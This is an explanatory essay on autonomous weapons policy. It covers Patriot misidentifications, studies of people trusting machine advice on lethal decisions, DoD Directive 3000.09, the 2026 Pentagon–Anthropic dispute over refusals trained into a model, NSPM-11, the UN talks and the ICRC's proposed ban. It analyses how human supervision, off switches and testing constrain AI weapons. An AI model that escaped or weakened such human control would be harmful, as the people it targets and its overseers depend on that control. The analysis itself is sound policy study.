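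In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait misclassified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, trusted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. British investigators found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

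The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. It added that with 41,000 allied flights and 60 batteries, the system had millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Even a very rare error was therefore likely to kill someone. Operators who have seen the system be right hundreds of times have little reason to doubt it when it is wrong.

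People will defer to a machine even without such a record. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) showed participants a rapid series of aerial images marked as containing enemies or civilians, then asked them how one of the images had been marked. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible gave a random opinion, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

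When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision about whether to kill in 62% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. In the first experiment, these reversals cut the share of correct identifications from 72% to 54%. The robot's human appearance hardly mattered, since participants changed their minds almost as often when a plain machine displayed its opinion in a text box.

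None of the samples consisted of soldiers or police, and the participants never found out whether they had been right. They were unsure of their answers, so it was reasonable to consider a second opinion, but they gave it far too much weight. They were somewhat less easily persuaded when they had first seen civilians, which suggests some reluctance to kill. *Robots in the moral loop* found more resistance when the advice was about a moral choice. None of the people advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly, and several wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals. Someone may therefore reject a machine's advice on whether a strike is right while accepting its identification of who is in the building. Alternatively, people may defer to machines without admitting it.

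Speed makes checking harder. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives the example of a pilot who receives a list of targets from an accompanying drone during a fight and fails to notice that one target is a civilian aircraft.

People make errors like these without machines. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they shot at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

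Three reports that agree are convincing only if they are independent. Suppose the odds that an enemy is present start out even, and each report is four times as likely if the enemy is there as if not. Three independent reports raise the odds to 64 to 1. If the snipers and gunners saw an enemy mainly because the radio report had led them to expect one, the odds stay close to 4 to 1, and firing carries about a one in five chance of shooting the wrong people. Software that combines sensor data can make the same mistake if its designers treat related signals as independent evidence.

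Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped him, but he believes it would be wrong to let a machine make the decision. He argues that soldiers in ground combat have to infer intent from context, while AI only computes probabilities. His own case better supports using AI to flag contradictions than leaving the decision to humans, because the human judgement he wants to preserve failed that day. The case is still a good argument against trusting any single decision-maker, human or machine, whose inputs all support the same conclusion.

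The public knows much less about the 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by NDTV, that the strike killed an estimated 120 children and that the Pentagon had announced an investigation. It also reported that US forces used tools from the AI company Anthropic in operations against Iran, but it did not link any AI system to the choice of target. A Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Software could still have suggested the school as a target, so whether AI contributed to the strike remains unknown.

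Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could prevent some mistakes, for example by checking targets against public maps and alerting a person to anything odd. Such a check resembles the no-strike check that might have saved the hospital in Kunduz. It works only if the map is up to date and the person has time to act on the alert.

### What a fair comparison would measure

None of these studies tests trained people and a weapon's software on the same decisions about whom to shoot. *Human vs. Machine* comes closest, but it covers escalation between states. A fair test would give the people and the software the same sensor feed, time and options, including the option to give a warning. The people should be ordinary soldiers or police officers, as tired as they would be on duty, because critics of autonomous weapons have too often compared machines with an ideal human.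 The software should be the version that would be deployed, running on the weapon's own hardware.

Testers have to count wrongful shootings and missed attackers separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers shoot 5% of innocent people and miss 10% of attackers, while a machine shoots 2% and misses 30%. If 10 of every 1,000 people are attackers, the machine shoots about 30 fewer innocent people and misses two more attackers. The machine does better unless missing an attacker is at least 15 times as bad as shooting an innocent person.

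If half of the 1,000 are attackers, the same machine spares only 15 more innocent people than the soldiers do but misses 100 more attacks. The soldiers then do better unless a missed attack is less than about a sixth as bad as a wrongful killing. Half of the men in Correll's game were armed, which is sensible for studying bias, but a buyer who relied on a test with these proportions could pick the wrong machine for a street where almost everyone is harmless.

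Tests should include a third group, in which people use the machine's advice. The Patriot crews and Holbrook's participants suggest that such a team can do worse than the person alone, so separate tests of the person and the machine can't establish the team's error rate. Testers would also need opponents who can deceive both sides and learn from earlier rounds.

Detecting rare errors requires very large tests. If a machine wrongly shoots no one in 300 independent encounters with innocent people, its true error rate could still be 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free encounters. Those encounters also need to vary, because software that passes the same scene 30,000 times might still fail in fog.

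As with stun devices, a lower error rate may not reduce overall harm if commanders and police use force more often once they have the machine. A comparison must therefore also include how often they choose force with the machine available, which no laboratory can measure in advance.

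## Human judgement: what military rules now require

Governments have had to write rules for autonomous weapons before anyone has run a fair test of whether soldiers or weapon software make better decisions about whom to shoot. Most of these rules deal with human judgement, meaning the part of a decision to use force that a policy reserves for a commander or operator. Few set a standard for how well a machine must choose its targets.

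Some rules place duties on people, such as a commander's duty to cancel an attack once it becomes clear that the civilian harm would be excessive. Others govern the machine's design, such as a requirement for a control that lets an operator switch it off. An army needs both, because a commander can use a well-designed weapon unlawfully, and even a careful commander cannot cancel an attack if the weapon cannot receive the order.

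### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, is one of the most detailed public policies on autonomous weapons. It requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a drone with target lock, attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

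The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on what the weapon does, where it operates, how much time there is and how it might fail. This is reasonable for a ship under missile attack, whose crew might not survive if an officer had to approve every shot. But the phrase sets no minimum, so an official could decide that one human decision at launch is enough for a drone that then spends hours searching for targets. The directive does not clearly forbid this.

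The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each strike, though people often misread it. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes a news report that presented having a human in the decision-making process as official policy, and points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the 2012 version. War on the Rocks makes much the same complaint about misreadings of the current version. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the 2023 update left the wording on human judgement unchanged.

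A separate paragraph of the directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. Commanders must therefore weigh civilian harm against military advantage, because the law of war requires it. The directive does not require engineers to build that judgement into the weapon.

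The Pentagon's rules require an autonomous weapon to work against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon without limits on time and area. Operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. Relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology, which is hard with a model that learned its own rules from thousands of images.

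Testing has to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon behaves this way. The 2012 version required testing to "ensure" it. The newer wording is weaker but more realistic, because no test can rule out every failure. The directive requires the Pentagon's research chief to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability but gives no figure. An official could call the results sufficient after 300 error-free encounters with innocent people or after 30,000, though these support very different claims about the weapon.

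### Senior review and its exemptions

Some autonomous weapons need special approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The research chief joins them for the first approval and the acquisition chief for the second. If later changes to the software, targets or operating environment take the weapon outside what the officials approved, it needs a new review.

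Four groups of weapons do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment;
- autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, under the same two conditions;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for instance by jamming it.

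An automatic gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship is therefore exempt from the review as long as an operator supervises it. Since 2023, the same gun has also been exempt on a boat with no crew. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. But a robot that selects people to shoot on its own needs the review. So does a turret that selects people to hit with rubber bullets, because the non-lethal exemption covers only force against equipment. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

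A developer might submit the machine from the invented checkpoint, which fires at every alarm from its detector although only 16% of alarms are real. The senior officials could reject it as unreliable. But the directive sets no minimum probability that the target is an attacker and does not require the machine to be able to warn drivers or wait, so a machine with a threat-based rule could in principle pass. The commander who deployed it would still break the law of war, which presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. The driver's protection therefore comes almost entirely from the commander's duty rather than from the design rules.

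Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that high-level officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The deputy secretary of defence holds this power but cannot waive the legal review. There is a good argument for such a clause, since troops under attack from a new kind of drone cannot wait for two rounds of review. But urgent need is most common during a war, when a badly tested weapon would also do the most damage.

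There is little evidence of how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to go through it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say whether they had approved any weapon under the new version. Their silence could mean that the military has not proposed such weapons, or that developers keep their projects within the exemptions. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise offensive fully autonomous weapons, and knows of no report to the contrary. It adds that the Pentagon has not directly said so, and that projects such as Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce such weapons.

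The directive binds only the Defense Department, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*. It does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or police and border agencies.

### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new contract policy requiring AI suppliers to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of their models. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) infers from the order that the department would also reassess its own earlier restraints.

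The policy led to a dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first developer of leading AI models to put them on classified government networks. According to the company's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, it eventually gave up all its restrictions except its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

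In early March, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. The Pentagon ordered the company's products removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work. Two federal courts then reached different results, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. On 27 August, a judge in California set aside one designation, ruling that the law behind it applies only to adversaries who sabotage or subvert a system, which does not include a company that openly enforces its contract terms.

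On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The law covers "any person" who manipulates how a product works, and the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case.

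The dispute is partly about who may build restraint into a machine. A refusal that a supplier has trained into a model works somewhat like the block in Arkin's ethical governor, except that the army did not choose it. The Pentagon has a serious argument against such refusals. Commanders, unlike company executives, answer to an elected government for what their forces do, and a tool that unexpectedly refuses a task during a battle could get soldiers killed.

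But "lawful" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons, because no treaty deals specifically with them. Directive 3000.09 does not fill the gap, because it is a policy that the department can rewrite on its own. A lawful use can also go wrong because the software makes mistakes, as Amodei argued. The appeals court decided a question of procurement law and did not rule on whether any model is reliable enough to control a weapon.

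### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine, or official guidance, on how American forces choose targets, but did not announce it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person starting each action. A new chapter on the future describes an expected move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that fast wars and AI-equipped enemies may force the United States to adopt completely autonomous systems.

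If an operator must start each attack, the person in front of the weapon is not attacked while the operator is distracted. If the AI starts attacks and the operator only monitors them, an attack goes ahead unless somebody notices a problem in time to stop it.

The same doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" without providing them. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use. The chapter is a forecast, so it does not by itself authorise any weapon.

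The directive does not require a human in the loop for critical operational decisions. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that there always is one. That may well be true at present, but according to the doctrine, the practice is expected to change.

### NSPM-11 and the missing directive

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It orders the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also gives the secretary of defence, whom it calls the secretary of war, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year after that.

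The deadline was 3 September 2026. As of early December, no updated directive was public, and no reliable report described its contents. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 directive is therefore still the latest public version, and nobody outside the government can say with confidence whether its rules on human judgement will survive.

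The memorandum gives only general clues. AI that agencies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must operate within the law. "Controllable" means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action, and someone on the loop could do that as easily as someone in it. The update must respect the chain of command, but the memorandum does not repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" or mention proportionality. It describes reduced civilian harm as a benefit of AI but sets no rule to achieve it.

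Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, prevent its use or materially change it without the government's approval. This clause is clearly a response to the dispute with Anthropic. The military can still order its own safeguards, such as a program that blocks attacks on hospitals, but under this clause only the military can insist on them.

NSPM-11 also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject, along with the guidance issued under it. That guidance had explicitly barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people, and from removing a human from critical steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Other rules may still cover both points.

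Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to warn against a hasty update. Gallego (2026) argues that weaker testing would endanger American troops as well as civilians, which is a military reason for restraint even for someone who gives foreign civilians little weight. If an autonomous weapon killed people in an allied country, the ally might close its bases or airspace to American forces, so an enemy would have a reason to trick a badly tested weapon into killing people there.

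Supporters of an update also have a good case, because the 2023 definitions have gaps. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but according to Just Security, there is no clear limit on how broad such a group may be. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system.

The reports about Lavender in Gaza show why this matters. If a program proposes a man as a target and an officer approves him after 20 seconds, an operator has arguably selected the target. The bomb is then at most semi-autonomous and needs no senior review under American rules, even though the software did most of the choosing. The program itself might also be exempt from review, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapons.

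### What Congress may require

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. Under the draft, the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" would become part of the law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it on its own. The rules would also make the phrase more concrete by requiring, according to Liang, that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

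The bill would also write the existing review process into law and set up a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The register would be especially useful for rare errors, because a single unit may never see enough of them to notice a pattern. Another provision would ban using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but not using it to choose nuclear targets.

The draft bill encourages the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons and leaves designers to choose between a threat-based rule and a more careful one. Its safeguards would also depend on staff at the Pentagon's office for operational testing, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

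The House version is shorter and would mainly tell the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive. The final wording was still uncertain in early December, when Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described doubtful support in Congress for a related plan to create an Autonomous Warfare Command. The Pentagon wants this command to begin operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes its approved mission, which is about building affordable uncrewed forces quickly and "winning the cost exchange".

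### Civilian harm and the people who check

American policy on civilian harm became stricter on paper in 2022, when the Pentagon adopted an action plan to prevent, investigate and respond to it. A department instruction of December 2023 turned much of the plan into standing duties, and Congress passed a law establishing a centre of experts on civilian protection. In 2025, several news organisations reported that the Pentagon under Pete Hegseth was moving to close the centre and the policy office behind the plan. The department cannot repeal the law that established the centre, but it can reduce the centre's staff to very few people.

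The targeting doctrine of April 2026, by contrast, adds material on reducing civilian harm. The Pentagon called this one of the key updates, weeks after announcing an investigation into the strike on the school in Minab. Outsiders don't have the text, so they can't tell whether the new material imposes duties or only gives advice. Gallego asked Hegseth whether the group that develops autonomous weapons had anyone working specifically on civilian harm.

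In 2021 the Pentagon issued a related policy, six principles for responsible AI that include continuous monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how developers follow them by surveying officials from ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most had taken at least first steps to comply, but four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

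Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are easier to interpret. The office that helps developers apply the principles was allowed to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February, and the auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the other seven.

### Britain, China and Russia

Britain's defence ministry said in 2022 that it opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". That involvement can include decisions during design and before launch, and the ministry accepts that real-time supervision may sometimes be an unnecessary constraint, although its wording sounds stricter than the American phrase. The British government has said it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. Britain has also joined Additional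 Protocol I, so the treaty's rules on proportionality and precautions bind it directly, as does the duty to review the legality of new weapons.

China supports a ban in principle on what it calls unacceptable autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it listed five characteristics of such a weapon: it is lethal, no human intervenes at any stage, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the ban would cover almost none, because an off switch would be enough to exempt a weapon and few commanders would choose one they could not stop. A country could therefore support the ban and still build nearly any autonomous weapon an army would want.

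Russia rejects a new treaty and says existing law is sufficient. It accepts that people should control weapons but wants each state to decide how, and it objects to "meaningful human control" as a legal standard. This position would not clearly rule out the drone used in the Zaporizhzhia attack, even if its software did pick the aim point. Existing law did apply to that attack, because Russia has also joined Additional Protocol I.

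The three positions are far apart in wording but have something in common with American policy. None requires a person to approve each strike.

### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised text that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including Britain but not China or Russia. The declaration is not legally binding.

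Governments that endorse the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy promise to review military AI for legality, have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences, and train people not to trust AI output too readily. They also promise to test systems throughout their life cycles and to keep the ability to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. These are sensible measures against error, but they would not prevent a government from building a reliable machine that fires as soon as it detects a lawful target.

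### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a 1980 treaty on certain conventional weapons. Their expert group decides by consensus, so one state can block a decision. In 2023, the UN set a goal of a binding treaty by 2026. The group's task was only to draft elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

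The experts agreed on a set of elements on 4 September 2026. Drafts that the group had negotiated by the end of 2025 show the main lines, though the agreed wording may differ:

- The text concerns weapons that identify or select targets and attack them without human intervention in those tasks.
- States must not use such a weapon if they cannot do so in line with the law of war, including the rules on proportionality and precautions.
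- People must exercise "context-appropriate human judgement and control".
- States should limit a weapon's targets, operating time, area and scale of use where the law requires this.
- States should review weapons before use, train the people who use them and hold people responsible for violations.

The phrase "judgement and control" combines "judgement", which American diplomats prefer, with "control", which most supporters of a treaty want. Much of the remaining text repeats existing law. The limits on time and area are the most useful part for a commander who sets a maximum level of civilian harm in advance.

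A review conference in November had to decide what to do with these elements but, as A News reported, it ended with plans for two more years of expert talks, so the UN will miss its goal of a treaty by 2026. The main obstacle is political. In late 2025, more than 150 states supported a General Assembly resolution in favour of moving towards negotiations, but the United States and Russia both voted against it. The supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. That treaty would not bind countries that stayed out, which would probably include those whose armies are furthest ahead with autonomous weapons.

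### The ICRC's proposed ban

Since 2021, the ICRC has asked governments for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. All other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or radars, and only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. The treaty would also limit how long, how widely and on what scale these weapons may operate, and would require a person to supervise them and be able to intervene in time.

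Under the ICRC's proposal, a machine would almost never have to make the judgements it is worst at, such as recognising surrender, distinguishing a fighter from a farmer or deciding whether five civilian deaths are excessive. American policy already makes a similar distinction between equipment and people, since its exemptions for defensive weapons cover only those that target equipment. It requires an extra review for autonomous weapons that target people, whereas the ICRC would ban them.

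Opponents can object that enemy soldiers are lawful targets, and that an accurate machine might harm fewer bystanders than the artillery an army would use instead. The rule would also protect soldiers unevenly. A machine could attack a tank with four people inside but not one soldier on foot, who may be just as dangerous. The proposal allows this difference because a tank is easier to identify and usually has no civilians in it.

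A ban on targeting people would be difficult to enforce, because inspectors would need a drone's code, or wreckage as readable as the drones in Zaporizhzhia, to find out whether the drone is programmed to detect vehicles or people. Still, a ban would be much clearer to engineers and commanders than a requirement for "appropriate" judgement, and it wouldn't depend on working out how to infer a stranger's intentions.

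### The main texts compared

The table separates the people who decide, and their duties, from what each text requires of the machine.

| Text | Legal force | Proportionality | Restraint | Non-lethal options | Who decides, and duties on people | Requirements for the machine's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I (1977) | Binds member states; many rules also bind others as custom | Bans attacks with excessive expected civilian harm | Protects people who surrender or are out of the fight | No general duty to use them against fighters; attackers must warn civilians where circumstances permit | Those who plan or decide on an attack must take precautions and cancel it if it proves unlawful | None specific to autonomy; states must review new weapons |
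| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Internal Pentagon policy, which the department can change | Applies through the law of war | Weapon must stop or ask an operator if it cannot stay within its limits | Covers non-lethal weapons; no duty to try them first | Commanders and operators must take appropriate care; senior officials approve some weapons | Must allow human judgement, pass tests and have clear controls |
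| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Presidential order; gives outsiders no enforceable rights | No rule | No specific rule | No rule | Secretary of defence must update the directive | AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable |
| US targeting doctrine (April 2026) | Official military guidance, unpublished | Applies through the law of war; new material on civilian harm | Warns against over-reliance on AI | Not publicly known | Commanders are responsible for priorities, effects and timing | Expects AI that starts actions under human monitoring |
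| Senate defence bill for 2027 | Draft, not law in early December 2026 | Applies through the law of war | Operators must be able to stop the weapon | No known rule | Personnel must exercise appropriate judgement and keep ultimate responsibility | Supervision, manual control and records of target selection |
| British policy (2022) | National policy | Applies through Additional Protocol I | No specific rule beyond the law | No specific rule | People must be involved throughout the weapon's life | Must permit human involvement that suits the context |
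| Political Declaration (2023) | Political promise | General promise to obey the law of war | States keep the ability to switch systems off | No rule | Personnel take appropriate care; senior officials oversee the most serious uses | Testing, auditable methods and safeguards against failure |
| UN experts' elements (drafts to 2025) | Not binding | Repeats the existing rule | Limits on targets, time, area and scale | No specific rule | People exercise judgement and control that suit the context | Must allow use within the law |
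| ICRC proposal (2021) | Proposal for a treaty | Restricts use to places without civilians | Bans autonomous attacks on people | No specific rule | A person supervises and can intervene in time | Effects must be predictable; operators must be able to deactivate the weapon |
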